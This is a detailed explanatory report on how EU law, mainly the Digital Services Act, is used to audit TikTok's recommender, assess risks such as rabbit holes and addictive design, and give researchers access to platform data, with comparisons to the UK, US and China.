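A platform's explanations can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research on a TikTok feature that told users why they were seeing a video. For accounts that had never commented on anything, it explained 34% of videos with "You commented on similar videos". This does not establish a breach of Article 27, which concerns the general description in the terms and conditions, but it is a good reason to check such descriptions against what the recommender does. The feature has since disappeared, so nobody can repeat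 the test.

Article 38 also requires very large platforms to let users choose a feed that does not rely on profiling, though this feed does not have to be the default. An auditor can easily confirm that the option exists, but Solarova and colleagues point out that it might only reduce the data the recommender uses, while the platform still targets users by their behaviour.

Researchers could give one group of test accounts a history of watching cooking videos and another a history of watching football, then switch all of them to the feed without profiling. If the feeds still differed more between the groups than within them, the recommender would probably still be using the accounts' histories. Researchers would need to keep location and language the same across accounts, because a platform can show popular local videos without profiling anyone.

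### How TikTok rates its own risks

Under Article 34, a very large platform must assess its systemic risks at least once a year, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The risks fall into four groups:

- illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental wellbeing, along with gender-based violence

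The platform must consider how its recommender's design affects these risks. Article 35 requires it to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them, which can include testing and changing the recommender.

TikTok calls the material in a rabbit hole "Concentrated Content". In its 2025 risk assessment, which Isola analysed, TikTok acknowledged that recommendations based on a user's interests may narrow what they see, and that watching similar videos repeatedly may harm wellbeing even if every video follows the rules. TikTok rated the severity of this risk "Medium-High" and its probability "Likely", then lowered the overall risk from "Medium-High" to "Medium" after accounting for its safeguards.

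These ratings apply to a whole category, which includes rabbit holes, spending too long on the app and comparing oneself with others. A reader can't tell whether TikTok considers rabbit holes more dangerous than long sessions, or the risk higher for a 13-year-old than for an adult.

TikTok's main safeguard against rabbit holes is "dispersion", which spaces out videos on subjects such as extreme dieting and mental health. TikTok does not say how much repetition it allows. To support the "Medium" rating, it cited the removal of 20,766 videos under its suicide and self-harm policy and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges. As Isola notes, dispersion applies to videos that TikTok permits, so removal counts do not measure whether dispersion works.

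*Measuring Risk*, a paper by Chapman and Steinberg (2026) for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, raises a similar problem with TikTok's figures on user controls. TikTok reported that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords by March 2025. It had about 170 million monthly users there in the first half of that year, according to figures in Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, so about 1.5% had used the filters. Neither figure measures how well the filters worked for those people. TikTok could have reported how much less often they saw the subjects they had filtered out.

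In its 2026 risk assessment, TikTok also reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to 31 March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. This figure is hard to interpret because, as Scott and Jahangir (2026) note in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, it is unclear whether it covers all the AI-generated videos on the platform. It would be most of them if there were 100 million, but less than a tenth if there were a billion. They also caution that this year's reports do not establish whether companies are keeping users safe.

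### What TikTok's auditor tested

A platform chooses and pays its own auditor, but Article 37 sets some limits. The auditor cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. It also cannot sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit. If the auditor's opinion is not "positive", it must recommend changes. The platform then has a month to adopt a report on how it will make them, or to justify refusing and propose alternatives.

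The accounting firm KPMG carried out TikTok's first audit, covering August 2023 to June 2024. Solarova and colleagues compared it with audits of YouTube, Facebook and Instagram by another accounting firm, EY. They examined, among other duties, Article 27(3), which requires platforms that offer several recommender options to let users easily select and change their preferred one.

On YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the choice made a difference, but did not report how much. On Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that users could find the options and change them. For TikTok, KPMG could not determine whether changing the options had altered the recommendations properly throughout the period, because it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to the recommender. Solarova and colleagues describe TikTok's result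 as negative.

TikTok therefore did worse than Facebook and Instagram, but KPMG tried to apply a much harder test than confirming that a menu exists. A better audit result may only mean that the auditor used an easier test.

Solarova and colleagues attribute KPMG's difficulty to a basic limit of traditional audits, which examine a system at one point in time and cannot keep up with a recommender that constantly changes. They may be right, but TikTok may also have kept poor records of its changes. If so, the company could solve much of the problem by logging every major change and repeating a standard test after each one.

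It is unclear whether KPMG ran test accounts, because its detailed procedures are in confidential annexes. The auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of matters other than financial statements. Its techniques include inspecting documents and code, interviewing staff, watching a procedure and repeating it independently. Solarova and colleagues found that the four audits lacked advanced methods for assessing how algorithms behave, and they recommend that auditors simulate users. This suggests that KPMG did not use test accounts as research auditors do. The Commission's audit rules would allow test accounts, since they define a test broadly enough to include experiments and checks of algorithms.

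Without such tests, an auditor can confirm that a safeguard exists but not what it does to a feed. Suppose TikTok had a rule that two videos about sadness must never appear in a row. KPMG could read the rule, interview the engineers and watch the software apply it correctly to a sample of feeds. A user could still receive 50 videos about sadness in every 100, each followed by one on another subject. An auditor would discover this only by counting the videos about sadness in whole feeds, including the feeds of users who linger on them.

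KPMG also gave no opinion on TikTok's general duty to protect minors under Article 28(1), because the Commission was already investigating it. Auditors do not have to abstain in such cases. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions on matters under investigation, including the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), FTI's opinions broke with a norm that EY, Deloitte and KPMG were trying to establish.

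X has since changed auditors. That could discourage other auditors from being as critical, though it does not prove that X wanted a more lenient one. On the other hand, Scott and Jahangir report that FTI has now rated the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors, the second year in a row the site has received that rating.

Later audits cover more commitments, because Article 37 also applies to the voluntary codes of conduct that platforms sign. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that five of the seven very large platforms that had signed the code on hate speech included it in their 2025 audit reports, but TikTok did not. The audits for 2025–2026 add the code on disinformation, though this does not necessarily mean they test the recommender more thoroughly.

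### What the public can read and regulators can demand

The twice-yearly reports under Article 42 mainly cover content moderation. In February 2026, TikTok published figures for the second half of 2025, including 112 million content removals. Such reports can show how much content a platform removes and how many moderators it has for each language, but not how often the recommender showed a video before its removal, or to whom.

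Platforms publish their risk and audit reports once a year, and have up to three months after receiving an audit to do so. The first audits covered a period that began in August 2023, but the public could not read them until late 2024. If a platform's recommender had promoted harmful videos in the first few weeks of that period, the public would have waited more than a year to read the auditor's view of it.

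Platforms can remove confidential information and details that could weaken security or harm users from the public versions of their reports. They must send regulators the complete reports and explain what they removed. To compare platforms, readers can also use the yearly overview of the most prominent risks by the European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national coordinators. The second overview, published on 1 July, covers the protection of minors among other subjects.

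Regulators can ask for much more than the public ever sees. Under Article 40(1), the Commission or Coimisiún na Meán can request any data it needs to monitor TikTok's compliance, as long as it gives reasons and a reasonable deadline. Under Article 40(3), TikTok must also explain how it designed and tested its recommender and how the system works. (Researchers have separate routes to data under Articles 40(4) and 40(12).)

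The duty to explain testing may be the most useful part. Technology companies routinely give a new feature to some users but not others and compare the results. A regulator that learns of such a test can request the data, which may reveal much more about the feature's effect than a description of the code would.

### The Commission's case against TikTok in 2026

The Commission has issued three sets of preliminary findings on TikTok's design this year, all in the same formal proceedings. According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the proceedings had already produced preliminary findings on researchers' access to public data in October 2025. The advertising transparency part of the case ended that December, when TikTok made binding commitments.

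#### February: addictive design

On 6 February, the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) states that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing. The Commission argued that constantly rewarding people with new videos can put them into "autopilot mode".

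The Commission also considered TikTok's safeguards ineffective. According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*, users could easily dismiss the time-management tools, and the parental controls required time and skill from parents. The Commission suggested changes including disabling infinite scroll, introducing effective screen-time breaks and adapting the recommender.

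TikTok called this account of its platform "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

#### July: minors' accounts

The findings of 24 July concerned who can see videos that minors post. Minors can make their accounts public, which may let anyone watch their videos, even without a TikTok account. The For You feed can also recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user, according to *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), a notice from Malta's data-protection authority, the IDPC.

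Research auditors would find it hard to test how many adults TikTok shows minors' videos to. They can record every video in the feed of a test account registered to an adult, but they cannot see the ages of the people who posted the videos. TikTok knows the ages those people declared, so a regulator could ask it for the number.

#### November: rabbit holes

In its findings of 6 November, the Commission claims that TikTok did not properly assess how its recommender leads people into rabbit holes and did not take effective measures against them. According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), officials told reporters that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender.

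Martin reports that the Commission obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and examined some 20,000 videos in consultation with mental health professionals and system-design specialists. It chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, from trends such as "what I eat in a day". Officials argued that such videos can seem harmless individually but do damage through repetition. If they are right, removing more videos would not solve the problem.

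One official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This is plausible because test accounts can show that lingering on videos about a subject brings more of them, even if they can't show why. The Commission is keeping its methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for them, so outsiders cannot tell how many accounts received the 20,000 videos or whether there were control accounts. If 200 accounts received 100 videos each, the evidence about typical feeds would be much stronger than if four accounts received 5,000 each. TikTok can examine the investigation file, so it is better placed than independent researchers to find weaknesses.

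The Commission found that dispersion did not sufficiently reduce repetition and that refreshing the feed helped only briefly. It also concluded that pressing "Not Interested" may not be enough, because the recommender puts viewing time ahead of the user's stated choice.

Kaplan and colleagues' experiments partly support the officials' claim that the button stops working after a while. Unwanted topics returned in five of 15 runs after test accounts had pressed the button and then started watching the topic again. But in their first cooking test, pressing it reduced the topic to roughly the level seen by an account that skipped everything, so the button can work well for at least a few hundred videos. Confirming the officials' claim would take a longer test, and results for cooking may differ from those for sadness or body image.

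The Commission wants TikTok to give explicit preferences more weight, stop using viewing time, make user controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. Without viewing time, the recommender would have much less data on most people. The users with the least personalised feeds in Vombatkere and colleagues' study liked only 3% of their videos, whereas TikTok can record how long they watched every video.

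Such a change would help people who linger on upsetting videos without wanting more of them. It would do less for people who like or search for those videos, because both are deliberate actions. The Commission's description of rabbit holes includes likes as well as viewing time, so dropping viewing time would probably weaken rabbit holes but not end them.

TikTok responded by accusing the Commission of misrepresenting the platform's architecture and its commitment to safety, and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The findings are preliminary. TikTok can respond in writing, and the Commission must consult the European Board for Digital Services before it can rule that TikTok broke the law. TikTok could also offer binding commitments, as it did over advertising.

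The case may affect other platforms before it ends. Officials described it as a "scene setter" for the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September. The Act would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children.

### Does risk assessment let platforms grade themselves?

Critics argue that the DSA lets a platform assess itself. TikTok decides how to define a risk, which safeguards to count and how much risk remains. It then pays the auditor that checks its assessment.

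Chapman and Steinberg support this criticism by comparing the risk assessments with internal documents from US lawsuits. TikTok knew that 19% of users aged 13 to 15 and 25% of those aged 16 and 17 were active between midnight and 5 a.m. A senior executive was willing to "accept a 5% drop in stay time" when TikTok introduced screen-time tools for groups such as minors and excessive users. The most active tenth of 13- to 17-year-olds spent more than four hours a day on the app, so a 5% drop for them would be about 12 minutes a day.

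TikTok also tested the effect of its screen-time tools. An expert for the plaintiffs said the tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. Chapman and Steinberg found that the risk assessments mostly list safeguards and largely omit data of this kind. TikTok could have reported how well at least some of its safeguards worked.

The court documents are limited evidence about the EU. Most of those released so far support the plaintiffs' arguments, some predate TikTok's current tools, and they contain little about the recommender. They are also easy to misread. According to one expert report, 10 million people used TikTok for more than six hours a day, and Chapman and Steinberg presume that they were American minors. But TikTok's document puts six hours at the 99th percentile. Ten million people would then be 1% of a billion, which fits TikTok's worldwide audience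 much better.

TikTok may have better evidence about rabbit holes too. Martin describes a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which found that the company had excluded about 10% of its users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. This control group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022. US senators demanded answers from TikTok in August. If TikTok assigned users to the group at random, comparing them with everyone else would show what the changes achieved.

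Suppose 5% of users without the safeguard received more than 20 videos about depression in a day, compared with 3% of users with it. The safeguard would have reduced heavy exposure by 40%. But 3% of TikTok's 178 million monthly users in the EU is more than five million people. TikTok could truthfully report that the measure works, and the Commission could reasonably reply that it isn't enough. Neither could make that argument from a rating of "Medium".

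Defenders of risk assessment can answer that even a generous self-assessment gives regulators a record they can use. Once TikTok has written that repeated exposure may harm people, it can hardly claim that the problem was unforeseeable. Article 34 also requires platforms to keep the supporting documents for at least three years and hand them over on request. In November, for example, the Commission said that TikTok had identified some of the problems itself, in its risk assessments, but had failed to analyse them properly or set appropriate safeguards.

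A company has a reason to write as little as possible if it expects regulators to use what it writes against it. The DSA discourages this by making an inadequate assessment a breach in its own right, and in both its February and November findings the Commission faulted TikTok's assessments as well as its safeguards. But someone must first show what an assessment missed. The Commission spent two and a half years developing ways to investigate TikTok, and it cannot easily do the same for every platform and every risk.

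The Commission wants TikTok to carry out regular testing. If TikTok had to include the results in its yearly risk assessment, regulators could check whether fewer people than the year before were receiving long runs of videos about depression.

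## How researchers obtain platform data under EU law

Regulators can demand TikTok's internal records directly, but researchers have to use separate routes under Article 40 of the DSA. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes two. Under Article 40(12), researchers ask the platform itself for data that is already public on it, such as videos and their view counts. Under Article 40(4), they can seek non-public data, such as which videos TikTok showed to whom, but they have to convince a Digital Services Coordinator, who then requests the data on their behalf.

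| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The platform | The coordinator where the platform has its EU base; for TikTok, Coimisiún na Meán |
| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation, such as a university |
| Permitted purpose | Studying systemic risks in the EU | Studying those risks or the platform's measures against them |
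| Usual form | A research interface or content library | A data transfer, or access inside a secure computer system |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days for the coordinator's decision, then a deadline for the platform |

Some conditions apply to both routes. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what their project needs. They can be based outside the EU, as Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS pointed out in a talk that Bruns (2026) summarises in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search*, but the risk they study must be in the EU.

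### Public data and TikTok's research interface

TikTok provides public data mainly through its research interface. Approved researchers can request, for example, videos posted in Germany in a given week with a given hashtag. They receive a record of each video, with details such as its description and view count, but nothing about whose feeds it appeared in.

The records have gaps. In their 2026 evaluation of the interface, Bai and Gu received transcripts for only about 10% of the content, and the view counts were lower than those in data collected by hand. Without transcripts, a search for "lose weight" misses videos where someone says those words but the caption doesn't include them.

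If the interface understates every video's views by the same proportion, totals are too low but comparisons between videos still hold. If the proportion varies, comparisons are wrong too. Suppose weight-loss videos receive 10% of all views, but the interface records only 60% of their views and 90% of views of other videos. Researchers would then estimate that weight-loss videos receive about 7% of all views.

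### Does Article 40(12) permit scraping?

Article 40(12) requires platforms to give access to data that is "publicly accessible in their online interface", but it does not mention scraping. Recital 98 of the DSA adds that platforms should not prevent eligible researchers from using such data. When the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, one of its objections was that X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping. The Commission therefore seems to believe that Article 40(12) protects at least some scraping.

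It is unclear how far that protection goes. A university team that scrapes public videos to study eating disorders among EU teenagers has a good case for it. A team that runs test accounts has a weaker case, because the videos in a feed are public but the selection one account receives is not. Article 40(12) also gives no explicit right to open accounts under invented names. Data-protection law still applies to scraped data, since a public video can reveal a lot about the person in it.

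### Enforcing access to public data

Platforms decide for themselves whether a researcher qualifies for public data. A researcher who believes TikTok wrongly refused them can complain to a coordinator or the Commission, but the Commission uses complaints to look for systemic breaches and will not give an opinion on individual cases, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency. Suing may not help either, because the EU's courts have not clarified whether individuals can enforce the DSA against a platform themselves, according to Peers.

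In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. It said burdensome procedures and tools often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Neither case seems to have ended. Meta has since made binding commitments in response to other findings from the same month, but the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* (2026) describes changes to how users report content and challenge moderation decisions, not to researchers' access.

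Two other cases are further along. AliExpress, a Chinese shopping platform, made binding commitments on public data in June 2025. After the December fine, X had to submit a plan for fixing its data access and advertising archive. The Commission approved a plan in mid-July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Approval does not prove that researchers now get the data they need. They could test that by recording how long X takes to answer applications, how many it rejects and whether the data matches what they can see on the site.

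### Applying for non-public data

The procedure for obtaining non-public data is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025 supplementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), usually called the delegated act. It came into force on 29 October 2025.

#### Eligibility and application

Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven criteria. Besides meeting the conditions for public data, applicants must belong to a research organisation, study a systemic risk in the EU or a measure against one, and commit to publishing their results free of charge.

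Researchers apply through an online portal, either to the coordinator in their own country or directly to the one where the platform is based. A Dutch team that wants TikTok data can apply in the Netherlands, but the Dutch coordinator only gives an initial assessment, and the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes the decision. It accepts documents only in English or Irish.

The application must describe the data, explain why the project needs it and set out how the researchers will protect it. If any of the data is personal, they also need a legal basis under the GDPR for using it and must show that they have assessed the risks to the people concerned.

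Coimisiún na Meán expects researchers to check first whether public data would be enough. Researchers can still ask for data that is available elsewhere if they can justify the request, for instance with evidence that the other source is unreliable. An evaluation such as Bai and Gu's could therefore support an application for more accurate view counts.

#### The reasoned request

The coordinator has 80 working days to accept or reject an application, but can extend this deadline if it gives reasons. In Ireland, the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009) also lets the regulator require more information from applicants before it decides.

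If the coordinator accepts, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies when access must begin and end and how the platform must provide it. The coordinator also publishes an overview on the portal, including the research topic and a description of the data.

The platform can ask the coordinator to amend the request only if it does not have the data, or if sharing the data would create significant vulnerabilities for the security of its service or for confidential information, particularly trade secrets. In either case, it must propose another way of providing the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. If the platform is not satisfied with the coordinator's answer, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator can decline to take part, and either side can go to court at any point.

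| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator | 80 working days, with extensions |
| Ask for an amendment | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on the amendment | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Appoint a mediator and begin | Coordinator and platform | 20 working days |
| Finish mediation | Coordinator and platform | 40 working days |

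If every step takes the maximum time, almost eight months pass between the application and the end of mediation, even without extensions, public holidays or court cases. The platform may then need more time to prepare the data. This is slow for research on a recommender that can change from month to month, although the data can cover an earlier period.

#### Secure access

The coordinator decides how researchers receive the data. The platform can send them less sensitive data. For more sensitive data, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, a computer system in which researchers analyse the data without taking a copy away. The system's operator must identify each user, record who has had access and provide enough computing power for the project.

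The platform must also supply the documentation that researchers need to understand the data, including changelogs, unless these would expose a significant vulnerability. A log of changes to the recommender could be as valuable as the data to anyone studying a feed. Such a log might have helped Mosnar and colleagues explain why their results differed from those of 2021.

Researchers face continuing checks on their compliance with the terms and can lose access at any time, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the Irish law firm Matheson.

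### What feed data researchers can request

The delegated act gives examples of the data that researchers can request. Several would help to explain a feed:

- records of which videos each user saw and how they responded
- data used to personalise recommendations
- user profiles and data about profiling
- results of A/B tests, the experiments that platforms run on new features
- changelogs for moderation systems

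The list is not exhaustive. Each platform must also publish a catalogue of data that researchers can request, but researchers can ask for data outside it, which matters because Weller considers the catalogues superficial so far.

Annabell (2026) notes in *Regulating a floating signifier* that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". She argues that platforms can exploit this by treating data as ready-made, anonymised tables of numbers. In the consultation on the delegated act, Amazon and Booking.com wanted to limit the term to raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data at all. TikTok's data catalogue lists mainly numerical measures, while the catalogue of Zalando, an online fashion retailer, includes A/B tests and documents about moderation.

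Annabell worries most about researchers in the humanities and social sciences, who may need internal guidelines or design documents instead of numbers. Meta argued that platforms should not have to create data they don't already hold, for example by building new logging systems. That position may matter more to researchers who study recommenders.

Suppose TikTok predicts how likely a user is to finish each candidate video, ranks the videos and then deletes the predictions. Researchers who asked for last month's predictions could get only the videos that TikTok showed, because the delegated act recognises that a platform cannot share data that does not exist. Broadening the definition of "data" would not recover the deleted predictions, so researchers would need either a rule requiring platforms to keep them or a request for future data that TikTok agreed to record.

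### Applications and decisions so far

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access, but thought new guidance was improving the process (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026).

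Coordinators had not approved any applications by 16 September, according to Bruns' notes on Weller's talk, so no vetted researcher could have received data under Article 40(4) by then. The last of the 80-working-day deadlines for the 49 applications had passed the week before, so coordinators had presumably rejected the applications or extended the deadlines.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) give a public account of one rejected application in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer applied on the day the portal opened to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their request included public posts that they could not obtain reliably through TikTok's research interface, as well as non-public data such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines.

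Coimisiún na Meán rejected the application in February 2026 because it failed five of the seven criteria. The researchers could not prove that they worked for a university, because their documents were not in English or Irish. They also gave too little detail about their independence, their security measures, what they would publish and why they needed the data for the period requested.

Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves because they prepared the application like one for a research grant. The regulator needed much stronger evidence, since a platform could challenge a decision against it in court. They advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers and its data-protection and security officers from the start.

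Their rejection is weak evidence of how a better application would do, because they applied before much of the official guidance was available. It is more worrying that no application was approved in more than ten months. Most applications could have been poor, or coordinators could be too strict or have too few staff. Ireland's regulator handles most of the largest platforms, so a staff shortage there would delay research across the EU. Published reasons for each rejection would make it easier to tell these explanations apart.

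### Are girls shown more weight-loss videos because of their gender?

Suppose researchers want to know whether TikTok shows 14-year-old girls more weight-loss videos because of their declared gender. They would need to establish that girls receive more of these videos than boys do, and that declared gender is the reason.

| Evidence | What it could settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
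| Public data | How many weight-loss videos people post, and how many views they get | Whether the viewers are girls |
| Exposure logs | Whether girls receive more of them, and how many more | How much of the gap comes from gender and how much from behaviour |
| A platform experiment on the use of gender | The effect of gender on real users' feeds | The effect over periods longer than the experiment |
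| Test accounts | The effect of a gender signal when behaviour is the same | How much real girls see, and effects too small to detect |

A request for declared gender may cover few teenagers, because TikTok does not seem to ask new users for their gender. It may have an inferred gender for many more. Researchers should request both, along with the number of accounts that have each. Inferred gender alone would not answer the question, because TikTok may infer it from what the users watched.

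#### What exposure logs would show

Imagine that researchers obtain logs for a large random sample of 14-year-olds whose declared gender TikTok knows. They divide the accounts by whether the user watched any weight-loss video to the end in the first week, then measure how much of the feed such videos make up in the following month. The numbers here are invented:

| First week | Girls in this group | Weight-loss videos in their later feeds | Boys in this group | Weight-loss videos in their later feeds |
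|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched none to the end | 60% | 2.2% | 90% | 2.0% |
| Watched at least one | 40% | 12.0% | 10% | 11.0% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.1% | 100% | 2.9% |

If everyone receives the same number of videos, weight-loss videos make up 6.1% of girls' feeds and 2.9% of boys'. Test accounts could not establish this difference, because it depends on what real teenagers do.

The logs also suggest that behaviour explains most of the gap. If only 10% of girls had watched a weight-loss video in the first week, as among boys, the share in girls' feeds would have been:

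0.9 × 2.2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3.18%

This is 0.28 points above the boys' share, but the effect of gender could be larger or smaller than that. It could be larger if TikTok had used gender to show girls more weight-loss videos in the first week. More girls would then have had the chance to watch one, and the calculation would count an effect of gender as an effect of behaviour. It could be smaller because a girl who watched ten weight-loss videos is in the same group as a boy who watched one.

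Researchers could reduce this problem by looking at the first 20 videos each new account received, because differences that early can hardly result from what the user has watched on TikTok. Even then, gender would not be the only possible cause, since girls and boys might join from different places or after following links to different videos.

#### What a platform experiment would show

The best evidence would come from an experiment in which TikTok ignored gender when choosing videos for a random half of 14-year-old girls. The effect of gender would be:

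effect = average share when TikTok uses gender − average share when it ignores gender

The two halves should be alike in everything else, including interests TikTok cannot observe, because chance decides which half each girl is in. TikTok would have to ignore both declared and inferred gender, since the recommender could otherwise use one in place of the other. To measure the effect of declared gender alone, TikTok would need another group for which it ignored only declared gender.

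Article 40(4) gives researchers access to data but does not let them order an experiment. If TikTok has never tested a recommender without gender as an input, researchers have no results to request. TikTok is more likely to have tested changes such as spacing out videos about dieting. Those results could show whether a safeguard protects girls as well as boys, but not whether gender caused the difference.

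#### What still needs test accounts

Without a suitable platform experiment, researchers would need test accounts set up as 14-year-olds, some with girls' names and some with boys' names, that all follow the same viewing rule. Exposure logs could make that rule more realistic by showing how long real 14-year-olds watch and how often they skip.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.28-point difference with 200 videos per account, researchers would need almost 900 accounts per gender even if the within-account correlation were only 0.01, and more than 6,000 if it were 0.1. An audit of realistic size could detect or largely rule out a difference of several percentage points, but not one this small.

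Researchers could also use test accounts to check TikTok's logs. They could record every video that a few dozen test accounts received, then ask TikTok for its records of the same accounts. Any videos missing from those records would suggest that the logs of real users are incomplete too.

### Privacy, trade secrets and gaming

Privacy is the most serious objection to sharing exposure logs. A log full of weight-loss videos might suggest that a teenager has an eating disorder, and a detailed viewing history can identify someone even without a name. Platforms can also point to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data about millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. But Weller notes that some platforms regularly sell the same data they call too sensitive for researchers.

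Researchers could answer the question about weight-loss videos without seeing anyone's full history. TikTok could provide each account's age, gender and daily number of weight-loss videos, but then researchers would have to trust TikTok's definition of such a video. TikTok might also object to having to create new data. Researchers would do better to label the videos themselves inside a secure environment and export only totals for large groups. This costs more, but it protects teenagers' privacy without leaving the most important judgement to the company being studied.

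Data-protection rules also limit which records exist. In its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, advises platforms not to permanently store users' estimated ages solely to comply with the DSA's rules on protecting minors. If TikTok has only declared ages, a sample of minors will omit a 14-year-old who claims to be 18. The EDPB also wants platforms to stop collecting data for profiling while a user has chosen a feed that doesn't use profiling, so they may have little data to share about those users.

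The trade-secret objection is weaker here, because measuring how many weight-loss videos girls receive does not require the recommender's code or weights. Experiment results could reveal unreleased features, but researchers could examine the results in a secure environment and leave product details out of their publications. Under the European Commission's delegated act, commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing access, though they can justify stricter security.

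Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that if only the approved team can see the data, other scientists may be unable to check its results. A journal could ask for the analysis code and have a second vetted team run it in the same environment, but that team would need its own approval.

Platforms also worry that people could use what they learn about a recommender to manipulate it. If TikTok published its exact weights, sellers of diet products could design videos to exploit them. This is a good reason to keep the weights confidential, but not to withhold exposure logs from researchers who will publish only averages.

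TikTok could also manipulate the results, because it learns from the reasoned request what the researchers are studying. It could show girls fewer weight-loss videos while the study lasts. Researchers can make this harder by requesting logs from before they applied. They can also run test accounts throughout the process without telling TikTok and check whether the feeds change after the company receives the request.

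## Access rules and legal risks outside the EU

The DSA gives researchers access to platform data only for studying risks in the EU. It does not cover a study of what TikTok shows teenagers in Manchester or Chicago, and neither the UK nor the US currently gives researchers a right to platform data. China regulates the recommender of Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, but its rules do not give researchers this right either.

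| | Who may ask | For what | From whom | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, in force | Ofcom, the communications regulator | Information it needs to supervise online safety | Regulated platforms | Up to 10% of worldwide turnover |
| UK, possible scheme | Independent researchers | Information for research into online safety | Platforms that future regulations specify | For future regulations to decide; could include fines and criminal offences |
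| US, proposed federal law | Approved researchers at US universities and non-profits | Data needed for an approved project | Platforms with at least 50 million monthly US users | Enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| China, in force | The authorities | Registration details, a self-assessment, and data and technical help for inspections | Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and suspension of updates |

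### The United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires certain large or high-risk platforms to publish yearly transparency reports. Ofcom decides what each report must cover, which can include how many users encountered illegal content or content harmful to children. These figures would be more useful for studying feeds than counts of removed videos. Woodhouse (2026), in the House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act*, expects the Act to be fully implemented by mid-2027.

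Ofcom can also demand information directly. In February 2026, it asked Meta, TikTok and X how many posts they had removed or made less visible, and how many users had been exposed to harmful content. The companies challenged the demands as disproportionate, and X said complying would cost it millions of pounds. The High Court dismissed their case on 30 October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026).

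The value of the exposure figures will depend on what the platforms count as harmful. If TikTok counted only views of videos it later removed, it would miss someone who watched 50 permitted videos about sadness in a row. Ofcom can check some of this itself, since Ofcom (2025) says it may access services to monitor how their safety measures work.

Researchers in the UK cannot make similar demands of platforms. Ofcom's *Researchers' access to information from regulated services* (July 2025) sets out three ways to improve their access. The government could clarify what the law already allows, give platforms new duties with a regulator as a backstop, or create an independent intermediary between platforms and researchers.

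Section 154A of the UK's Online Safety Act, added by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, lets the Secretary of State make regulations that require platforms to provide information for independent research into online safety. It came fully into force on 20 August 2025. The regulations could put Ofcom or a new body in charge of access and allow it to send platforms "researcher access notices". They could not require a platform to break data-protection law or hand over legally privileged information.

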